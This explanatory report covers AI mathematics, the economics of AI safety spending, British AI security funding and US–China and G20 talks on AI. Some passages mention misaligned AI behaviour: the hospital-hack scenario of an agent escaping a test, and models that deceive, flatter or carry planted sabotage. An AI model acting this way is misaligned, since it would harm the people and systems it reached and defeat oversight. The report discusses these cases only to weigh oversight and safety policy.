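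Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, rejects the argument that a society that only wants true theorems should fund computing power because it now produces the most of them. For Aougab, mathematics is by definition something people do. A taxpayer need not accept that definition, but there is a more practical argument for training mathematicians, which is that somebody has to judge whether a formal claim is the right one and whether a result is worth using. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, warns of a possible future, without forecasting it, that starts with an explosion of papers and in which progress stalls even though AI is superhuman at mathematics.

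Training deserves the largest share of funding because it is the slowest to replace. A mathematician needs roughly ten years to get from first lectures to independent research, but a funder can buy computing time next month, probably at a lower price. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". Baker's career began long before the tool existed, and students who never struggle with a proof may not develop the judgement that makes AI useful to Baker.

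Training would have to change too. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that universities rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when they hire and teach, and less on papers alone. It also proposes research groups whose members think together and check AI's output. Interviews and talks take more staff time than counting papers and can favour confident speakers, but applicants cannot have an AI model do them instead.

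### Why other sciences may differ

A failed attempt at a proof uses only computing time. OpenAI's model got nothing publishable from at least 3,200 of the problems it tried. A laboratory that spent $10,000 on each such failure would have lost over $30 million. Most sciences also have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean and must rely on experiments. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent years talking to biologists, says their intuition for setting up an experiment "feels like witchcraft". Software and parts of theoretical physics are closer to mathematics because people or machines can check many answers without a laboratory. Funders should expect similar surges of results in those fields first.

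Solving a problem does not by itself raise economic output either. The Unique Games proof shows that certain better methods are impossible, which saves researchers from looking for them but does not give firms a product to sell. The proof of Aaronson's conjecture rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts never expected, and Aaronson notes that it does not change how anyone builds a quantum computer. Mathematicians worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis long ago by assuming it was true.

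Cryptography is the exception, because its security depends on some mathematical problems remaining hard to solve. Anthropic says that unreleased Claude models found theoretical flaws in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. AIAIAI.FYI also relays a Washington Post report that technology firms are hurrying to upgrade their encryption after US intelligence warnings about an unpublished AI discovery. If the report is right, the first large economic effect of AI mathematics will be the cost of these upgrades.

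## How much to spend on AI safety research

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems doing what people intend, detect when they don't, and stop people from using them for attacks. The worst outcome they try to prevent is AI killing everyone, so funders have to set budgets before it has ever happened. In 2025 the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much a society should spend to reduce this risk.

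### The price of a 1 percent risk

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use about $10 million when they judge safety rules.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same price to AI. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the payment over that time, and Jones estimates that they would pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year. This assumes the payment removes the whole risk, but research might remove only part of it.

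Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a danger they can see. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the best amount.

### The full model

In the full model, people spend a share s of output on safety every year until the danger arrives, once, after T years. The risk they then face is

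risk = R × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−ks))

R is the risk without any safety spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and k measures how effective the spending is over the whole period, T. In the main case, R is 1 percent, φ is one half and T is ten years. Jones also assumes that spending one year's entire output would remove half of the removable risk, which makes k 6.93. Each additional dollar removes a little less risk than the one before.

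People should raise s until another dollar of safety does them no more good than another dollar of consumption. In the main case, this happens when

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − s)²

The 0.005 is the half a percentage point of risk that spending can remove. The 122 is the value of a life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars equals about 180 years of consumption, but the figure drops to 122 because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and they discount the future slightly. The last factor falls as s rises, because giving up consumption hurts more when people have less of it. The two sides are equal at s = 0.158, so Jones's answer is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year.

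| Assumption changed | Best share of output a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| Risk is 0.5 percent at the start | 8.3 percent | 0.39 percent |
| Risk is 2 percent at the start | 23.2 percent | 1.20 percent |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent | 0.93 percent |
| A year's output eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent | 0.93 percent |
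| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 percent | 0.78 percent |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 percent | 0.62 percent |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 percent | 0.56 percent |

Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, with the starting risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the draws and zero in 33.1 percent. When the starting risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

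The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar removes too little risk to justify its cost. In the equation, this happens when the product 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, which is 4.2 in the main case, falls below 1. It does so if the starting risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, if money can remove only a tenth of the risk, or if spending a year's output would eliminate only a tenth of the removable part. The conclusion in Jones's published chapter is more cautious than the 15.8 percent figure: in most cases, spending at least 1 percent of output a year is justified even if people ignore future generations.

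### Why the main result is too high

The 15.8 percent figure, from the March 2025 version of the paper, is inconsistent with the value Jones places on reducing risk. Spending a full year's output costs $85,000 per person. In the main case, this removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, half of the 0.5 points that spending can eliminate. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of the cost, yet the model's recommended spending over the decade exceeds one and a half years' output.

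The calculation mixes two units of time. The 6.93 measures what ten years of output would achieve, while the 122 is the value of a life in years of consumption. Measured in decades, a life is worth 12.2, so the product falls from 4.2 to 0.42 and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The same mismatch inflates the other results in the table and the simulations.

With consistent units, spending on safety becomes worthwhile in the model once the starting risk passes about 2.4 percent. At a starting risk of 5 percent, the best share is about 8 percent of output a year. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If people also value one future generation, the best share is about 5 percent of output even at a starting risk of 1 percent. In the model, very large budgets are therefore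 justified only if the risk is several percent or people have some concern for those not yet born.

Smaller budgets are easier to justify. In the model, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the thousandth billion, but a young field probably has some cheap and useful projects left. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion in total to 340 million Americans, so a $1 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 3 chances in 10 million. Applying this test doesn't require guessing what a whole year's output would achieve, but someone still has to find projects that pass it.

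### Growth against extinction

The spending model assumes that companies will develop advanced AI regardless of the danger. An earlier model by Jones asked whether a society should want advanced AI at all. In that model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone, and people decide the highest risk they would accept.

How much risk from AI people would accept depends on how much they gain from becoming richer. Lecture slides by Jones (2025) put the acceptable risk at 33 percent if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If the gains shrink faster, as economists often assume, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less, because people who already live well value more years of life above more consumption.

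A simplified calculation shows why the difference is so large. If the remaining 40 years of a life are worth 180 years of consumption, each year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. Suppose well-being in a year is 5.5 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 4.5 now and stays below 5.5 however rich people become. Even instant and unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 18 percent (1 − 4.5/5.5). Growth takes time, and people would become somewhat richer without AI, so the acceptable risk in Jones's model is much lower.

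The result changes if AI also helps people live longer. If AI-driven growth halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, even people who gain little from extra consumption would accept a 25 percent risk from AI, because they would be trading one cause of death for another. This weakens the case for halting AI but not the case for safety research, which could let people have the cures at a lower risk.

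Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a risky AI with a safe one that costs a fraction of consumption every year for ever. Even if the risk is near the low end of AI experts' estimates, the planner in their model would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year for the safe version. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety. But this figure is the value of complete safety, which no one can currently provide. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says current safety methods have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

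### What governments, donors and companies spend

Actual spending is far below any of these figures. A column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, put it at 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified. If the benchmark was 1 percent of US output, or about $290 billion, that is roughly $90 million a year.

Britain's 2026 Budget shows in more detail what a government buys. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes "another £500 million" for testing leading AI models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, without itemising it. *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) lists the four largest items, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) adds two that the government confirmed on Budget day.

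| Item | Million pounds | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A laboratory to detect biological threats (100); surveillance and medical countermeasures (65) |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| Vulnerability centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Cyber defence by AI agents, including a 25 million challenge fund |
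| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting AI agents that escape their controls, and responding to them |
| Public-service cyber security | 24 | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| Total | 479 | |

The items fall £21 million short of £500 million, so the government either rounded up or included a smaller item that it did not announce separately. The wider AI package of more than £700 million also includes money for British technology firms, such as £60 million for a state investment fund.

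Only the £120 million for the institute (about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) is mainly for research on AI systems themselves. The biosecurity money counts too, because Jones's calculation covers anything that makes extinction less likely, and one of his examples is an AI-designed virus. The two items total £285 million. British output is roughly £3 trillion a year, so 1 percent would be about £30 billion. Even if Britain spent the £285 million in a single year, that would be only about a hundredth of that amount.

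Earlier public commitments are harder to total. The Prime Minister's Office counts a further £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets budgets for several years. But the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the 2025 review allocated £240 million to the AI Security Institute alone.

Private donors give similar amounts. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. Companies may well spend more than donors, but they rarely report safety research separately from their other research. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, twice the public money it receives. As with the Genesis Mission credits, the companies can supply these for less than their stated value.

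### Tools for steering research

AI companies earn money from better models, while everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe. Jones therefore thinks the market outcome is almost certainly inefficient and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue more generally that governments should influence which technologies people develop and how quickly.

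Grants pay researchers before they have results, which suits work where nobody can yet define success, such as finding out whether a model is withholding information. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Small grants let a funder fund competing ideas, but £200,000 pays for few experiments on the largest models.

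Governments can support safety research by allocating computing power to it. Computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI study cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A government can reserve part of a public supercomputer for safety researchers or require companies to set aside a share of their chips for safety work. A promise alone may not be enough. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. The regular reports that Chan and colleagues want from companies could show whether such a pledge was being kept. The rules would have to define what counts as a safety experiment, because some work, such as making a model follow instructions more closely,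 improves both safety and sales.

A funder pays a prize only for success, so it does not have to guess which team will succeed. For instance, a government could offer $50 million for a method that detects sabotage that independent testers have planted in an AI model. The test is a weakness because competitors will design their methods to pass it, and a method that finds planted sabotage may miss the kind that develops by accident. Prizes also favour teams that can pay their own costs for years.

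In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that does not exist yet. Several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, to give manufacturers a reason to supply poor countries. A government could make a similar promise for software that monitors AI agents in hospitals and power stations. If a firm needs $40 million to develop the software and has a one in four chance of success, the promised sales must bring in at least $160 million above production costs for the firm to expect to break even. The government pays nothing if every firm fails. The commitment works only for things a government can describe and use, so it cannot replace grants for basic research.

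### Can the field absorb more money?

One percent of US output would pay for 290,000 safety researchers at $1 million each a year, including computing costs. The field has perhaps a few thousand specialists, so a sudden hundredfold increase in funding would mostly raise salaries and support weak projects. If the field started with 3,000 specialists and doubled every year, it would take between six and seven years to reach 290,000. That might be soon enough if the danger is ten years away, but it would be too late if the danger is five years away.

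Some kinds of protection can grow faster than AI safety research because they need fewer rare skills. Governments can buy equipment for disease surveillance, or pay engineers to repair old software in hospitals, without waiting for a new generation of AI researchers. A funder could expand these programmes first and raise research budgets in steps, checking at each step whether the additional projects are still good.

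AI could also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For problems like these, a funder can get research done just by buying computing time.

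Work on these failures was unusually well suited to automation because the agents could check each attempt against a score, as Lean checks a proof. Much safety research has no such score. Nobody can directly measure whether a method will still work on a system more capable than its designers, so people have to judge which proposals are worth testing.

AI models are still poor at judging which safety proposals are better. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for a coin toss. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, and two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

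With 92 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about 10 points in either direction. The test therefore cannot show that the newer models are worse than the old one, or that any of them has a real tendency to choose the weaker proposal. It does suggest that getting better at other tasks has not made the models better at judging safety research. Expert labels are also an imperfect standard, since experts may share the same blind spots.

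Judging proposals could therefore become the bottleneck. People choose the better of two proposals 77% of the time and the best model only 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If agents produced ten times as many proposals, a funder relying on that model would finance many poor ones. The funder would do better to use AI agents where measurements can screen out failures, and to pay experienced people to choose among the remaining proposals and design new measurements.

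### Is the danger invented?

Some critics think companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, especially before selling shares to the public. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports this criticism and a reply from Coxon, an expert who was leaving Anthropic. Coxon said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt". The reply answers the charge of dishonesty but does not show that the risk is high, because sincere people can be wrong. The survey of AI researchers is broader evidence, but skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

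Other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that society can care about both and should study how they are connected. The British Budget partly addresses both, since better cyber defences help against ordinary criminals as well as future AI systems. Long-term research does compete with other spending, though, and optimal spending in Jones's model is zero if the risk is assumed to be 0.1 percent. Even under that assumption, a $1 billion programme would pay for itself if it removed about 1/3,400 of the risk.

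*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions another assumption, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people. Models like those of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner assume this and leave out what the superintelligence would gain by harming or helping them. If it had good reasons to cooperate in half of all such cases, the risk would be half as large. With consistent units in Jones's model, halving a 5 percent risk cuts the best level of safety spending from about 8 percent of output to less than 1 percent. Research into how such systems would behave could therefore be very valuable, even if it showed that a large safety budget was unnecessary.

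### Does safety work speed up AI?

Safety research can also make AI more useful and so bring the danger closer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on human judgements, partly to make it safer. The method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Automated safety research carries the same risk, because agents that can make a model more honest can probably also make it better at programming.

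Work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, which Jones cites, suggests that faster progress isn't always more dangerous. A society may be safest if it grows quickly through the period when it can build dangerous technology but is not yet rich enough to pay for protection. This holds only if people spend their new wealth on safety, and current budgets give little reason to assume they will.

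Safety funding can end up speeding up AI development, but a funder can avoid much of this problem by choosing projects such as disease surveillance and independent testing. These do little to make models more capable, and companies have less reason to pay for them. A company already gains from a method that makes its model more obedient and easier to sell, so public money for that method may only replace the company's own spending and leave it more to spend on the next model.

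## Government talks in 2026: the United States, China and the G20

A country that slows its AI companies to make the technology safer bears the burden alone, while other countries share the added safety and rivals may use the time to catch up. This gives governments a reason to act together. Between September and November 2026, they discussed AI at a meeting of G20 ministers and at two summits between the United States and China. They made few binding written commitments, and very few of those concern the taxes, benefits and forecasts that rapid growth would disrupt.

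### The G20 statement of 2 September

The United States chaired the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2026. The group's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and agreed on the G20 *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), which calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Many of its commitments begin with "we seek to" or "we aim to".

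The statement covers economic policy, but mainly the kind that suits steady growth. Ministers want to train workers, test AI in public services, protect intellectual property, compare technical standards and make supply chains more resilient. They don't mention AI that speeds up its own development, taxes on AI profits or income support for displaced workers.

In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ministers advised research agencies to simplify grant applications, pay for results where ordinary grants don't produce breakthroughs, and share what researchers learned from abandoned projects. They also want regulators to consider what society loses when it adopts a technology late. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* sums up the outcome as a request to avoid rules that would hinder innovation.

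*The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) is a one-page pledge for companies, with a blank space for the signatory's name. Companies that sign promise to invest in training "on a voluntary basis", but the pledge sets no amount or deadline, so a company could sign without spending anything new.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the agreement "a historic moment of unity", MeriTalk reports. G20 finance ministers, who met in the same state that week, backed investment in AI and computing, according to CADE Project's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). But MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of their statement and objected to wording on trade imbalances and public debt. An AI boom that raised interest rates could make public debt problems worse.

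### From Washington to Shenzhen

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists considered the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain. The two governments went further in late September, when Xi paid a state visit to Washington. China's official list of results, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

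Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and breaks into an American hospital's computers. US officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state, and Chinese officials could quickly call to explain. The call would help only if the Chinese officials knew about the escape and the US officials believed them. China's list does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

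The visit's economic results were about trade. The two countries arranged reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and extended their trade truce by just two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

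Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). Bessent referred to "major" military operations, so the agreement may not cover smaller ones. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign once.

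The Chinese account is more cautious. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

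Trump does not want worldwide AI rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He could hold this position and still reach an understanding with one rival, but a treaty among twenty governments would be much harder to reconcile with it.

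### Britain's warning letter and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had it published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They are "highly uncertain" but believe that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In passages quoted by The Straits Times, they add that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months".

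Part of their evidence comes from AI companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six working days of AI agent time for each day they work, compared with half a day at the start of the year. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, far more than its staff could watch.

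The institute's own tests, which measure the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone, are more direct evidence of how fast AI is improving. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and that the best newer models are improving faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, accepts that progress could also slow down, but warns that a speed-up could outpace the work of measuring new abilities and testing safeguards against them.

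Burnham responded by proposing a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office describes four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and criminals should be kept from using it. So far, the compact contains no commitments on taxes, jobs or growth.

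Leaders would sign it in November 2027, a long wait if AI progress speeds up as Chan and colleagues think it could. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the summit, and the institute will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. But he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

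| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Status | Economic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | G20 innovation statement | Written, voluntary | Training, research, standards, supply chains |
| 26 September | US–China AI Dialogue and incident channel | Written, few details | None on AI; separate tariff cuts |
| 19 November | People involved in major military decisions | Spoken | None |
| 19 November | "Joint guardrails" | Spoken, no details | None |
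| 19 November | US licences for chips that serve Chinese companies | Binding US rule | Trade and investment |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | None so far |

### Why rivals might sabotage each other

The United States and China might fail to cooperate even if both would gain from it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) models the race between them as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other. In practice, sabotage could range from withholding chips to a cyber attack on a data centre.

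Some made-up payoffs show how this works. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's, in points that combine growth and security.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **United States sabotages** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 8 points from sabotage and 6 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 3 points from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is worth 2 more points whatever China does, and China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore sabotage and get 3 points each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating. A promise made at a summit doesn't change this, because each side still gains by breaking it.

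A shared danger could remove the incentive to sabotage. Suppose each country's sabotage makes the race more reckless, and both countries lose 3 points in expected damage from an AI disaster. A country that sabotages then gains 2 points but loses 3, so both cooperate without a treaty. Root reaches a similar result by including risks such as misuse and loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation. This works only if the leaders believe in the danger, so the AI Security Institute's letter may matter more for persuading governments of it than for any rule that results.

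### Repeated dealings and verification

Countries deal with each other year after year, and the victim of a broken agreement can retaliate. Suppose both countries cooperate until one catches the other cheating, after which they sabotage each other for ever. A cheater gets 8 points a year instead of 6 until the other side notices, and 3 points a year from then on. If w is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, and cheating stays hidden for n years, cheating does not pay as long as

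w^n ≥ (8 − 6) / (8 − 3) = 0.4

The weight w is low if a government is impatient or thinks that the race may soon be over.

| Weight on next year (w) | Longest time cheating can stay hidden before it pays |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.7 years |
| 0.8 | 4.1 years |
| 0.5 | 1.3 years |
| 0.3 | 9 months |

Verification helps by shortening the time cheating stays hidden. Inspectors have less time to find it when AI advances faster. METR took eleven weeks to examine Anthropic, which is quick enough for every row of the table, but it had the company's permission and knew where to go.

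Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse, which contradicts this textbook result. Root also finds that the prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make it worse. The two results on repetition may differ because the textbook game stays the same every year. If a country that cheats this year can gain a decisive lead, its victim may be unable to retaliate later, and the threat of retaliation loses its force. Repeated dealings therefore support an agreement best if governments start while neither side is close to such a lead.

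An agreement is also limited by what inspectors can check. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts. A better algorithm is easier to hide because it fits on a memory stick. Inspectors would also need to see what the chips are doing, because a loop in which AI improves its own software does not need new buildings. Chips can be switched to other work quickly, as happened at OpenAI in August, when other models took up most of the computing power freed by restrictions on its Astra models.

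Few governments have people who could do these inspections. Burnham has offered other countries help from the British AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Hiring more inspectors would cost little. They would be useful even without a treaty, because finance ministries need many of the same measurements to tell whether AI development is accelerating.

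### The case for and against chip controls

A new US rule on AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese AI companies had been renting such chips abroad without importing them. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second tier.

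Supporters of the controls want to keep the American lead or gain time. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. The new rule may slow Chinese companies down. One of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia's chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

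Better software shortens the delay that the controls can cause. Suppose China has a tenth of the chips needed to build a certain AI system today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, China could build the system after about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1). With Ho's estimate of ten times a year, it would take one year. Both figures assume that Chinese researchers find or learn the same improvements. A delay of a year or two could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or test safeguards.

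Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own supply chain. Bessent's remarks partly support this argument. China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to develop its own, though Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind. As Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, the United States loses sales, a bargaining tool and a way to estimate how much computing power China has.

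The controls also strain the talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new curbs among the tests of the truce.

In the payoff model, the effect of chip controls depends on whether they reduce China's payoff from mutual cooperation or from cheating. If they cut the cooperation payoff from 6 points to 4, China has to give next year a weight of at least 0.8, instead of 0.4, to resist cheating for a year. If they cut the cheating payoff from 8 points to 7, the necessary weight falls to 0.25. Controls that stay in place however China behaves have the first effect. A licence that let Chinese companies use advanced chips in data centres open to inspectors would come closer to the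 second effect, because China would lose the chips if it broke the agreement. However, the companies would keep anything they learned while they had the chips.

### A coordinated pause

In September 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, so it has a reason to stop only if they do too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also outlined a plan to put a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

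A pause of this kind needs an agreed trigger. The threshold for accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy is an obvious candidate, but Cotra and the company disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed it, which shows how hard a trigger is to apply. Participants would need to let an outside body decide when the trigger has been met.

The governments would also have to agree on what to restrict. A ban on large training runs is fairly easy to check because such runs occupy many chips for months, but it would leave companies free to improve finished models. A ban on AI agents doing AI research would target the feedback loop directly, but inspectors would have to read records of what tens of thousands of agents were doing. A speed limit might cap the share of a company's chips that such agents can use, which would let some research continue but require the company to disclose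 figures it now keeps secret.

If AI adds half a percentage point to yearly growth, as the IMF expects, a one-year pause would leave output about half a percent lower in each later year. For an average American, this comes to about 425 dollars a year, or 8,500 dollars over twenty years. At the 10 million dollars per life that Jones uses, the pause would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of dying from AI by 0.085 percentage points. With RAND's median growth rate for autonomous AI, it would have to lower the risk by about half a percentage point. If companies only waited during the pause, it would just postpone the risk, so the case for pausing depends on what researchers could learn about safety in the meantime.

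Critics can also object that a pause favours whoever is ahead when it starts, which may include the company proposing it. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies would probably need a government's permission to pause together. An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so a pause in both countries would still depend on the two governments.

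### Plan A: ten more years

The most detailed proposal for a deal between the United States and China is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It recommends a course of action called Plan A, which it presents as a story about the future. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments act together to delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* has six named authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt.

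Plan A would slow research while the world keeps building computing power, according to Axios' *First look* (2026) and the discussion that followed the plan's release. Governments would hold back improvements in algorithms, so most of the remaining progress would come from more chips. They would also limit robot production. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau summarizes the plan's central claim as the need for a treaty on computing power instead of voluntary promises by companies.

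To check compliance, inspectors would count data centres, which are large enough to find, and AI companies would have to publish their research ideas. Outside scientists could then judge how dangerous a new system was, and neither government would have to rely on the other's word about what its companies had discovered.

A large stock of legal computing power also makes hidden projects less dangerous. If a country secretly ran 100,000 chips while the treaty allowed 50 million, it would control 0.2 percent of the total. If governments had dismantled all but 200,000 of the legal AI chips, the same project would have a third of the world's computing power and might win the race.

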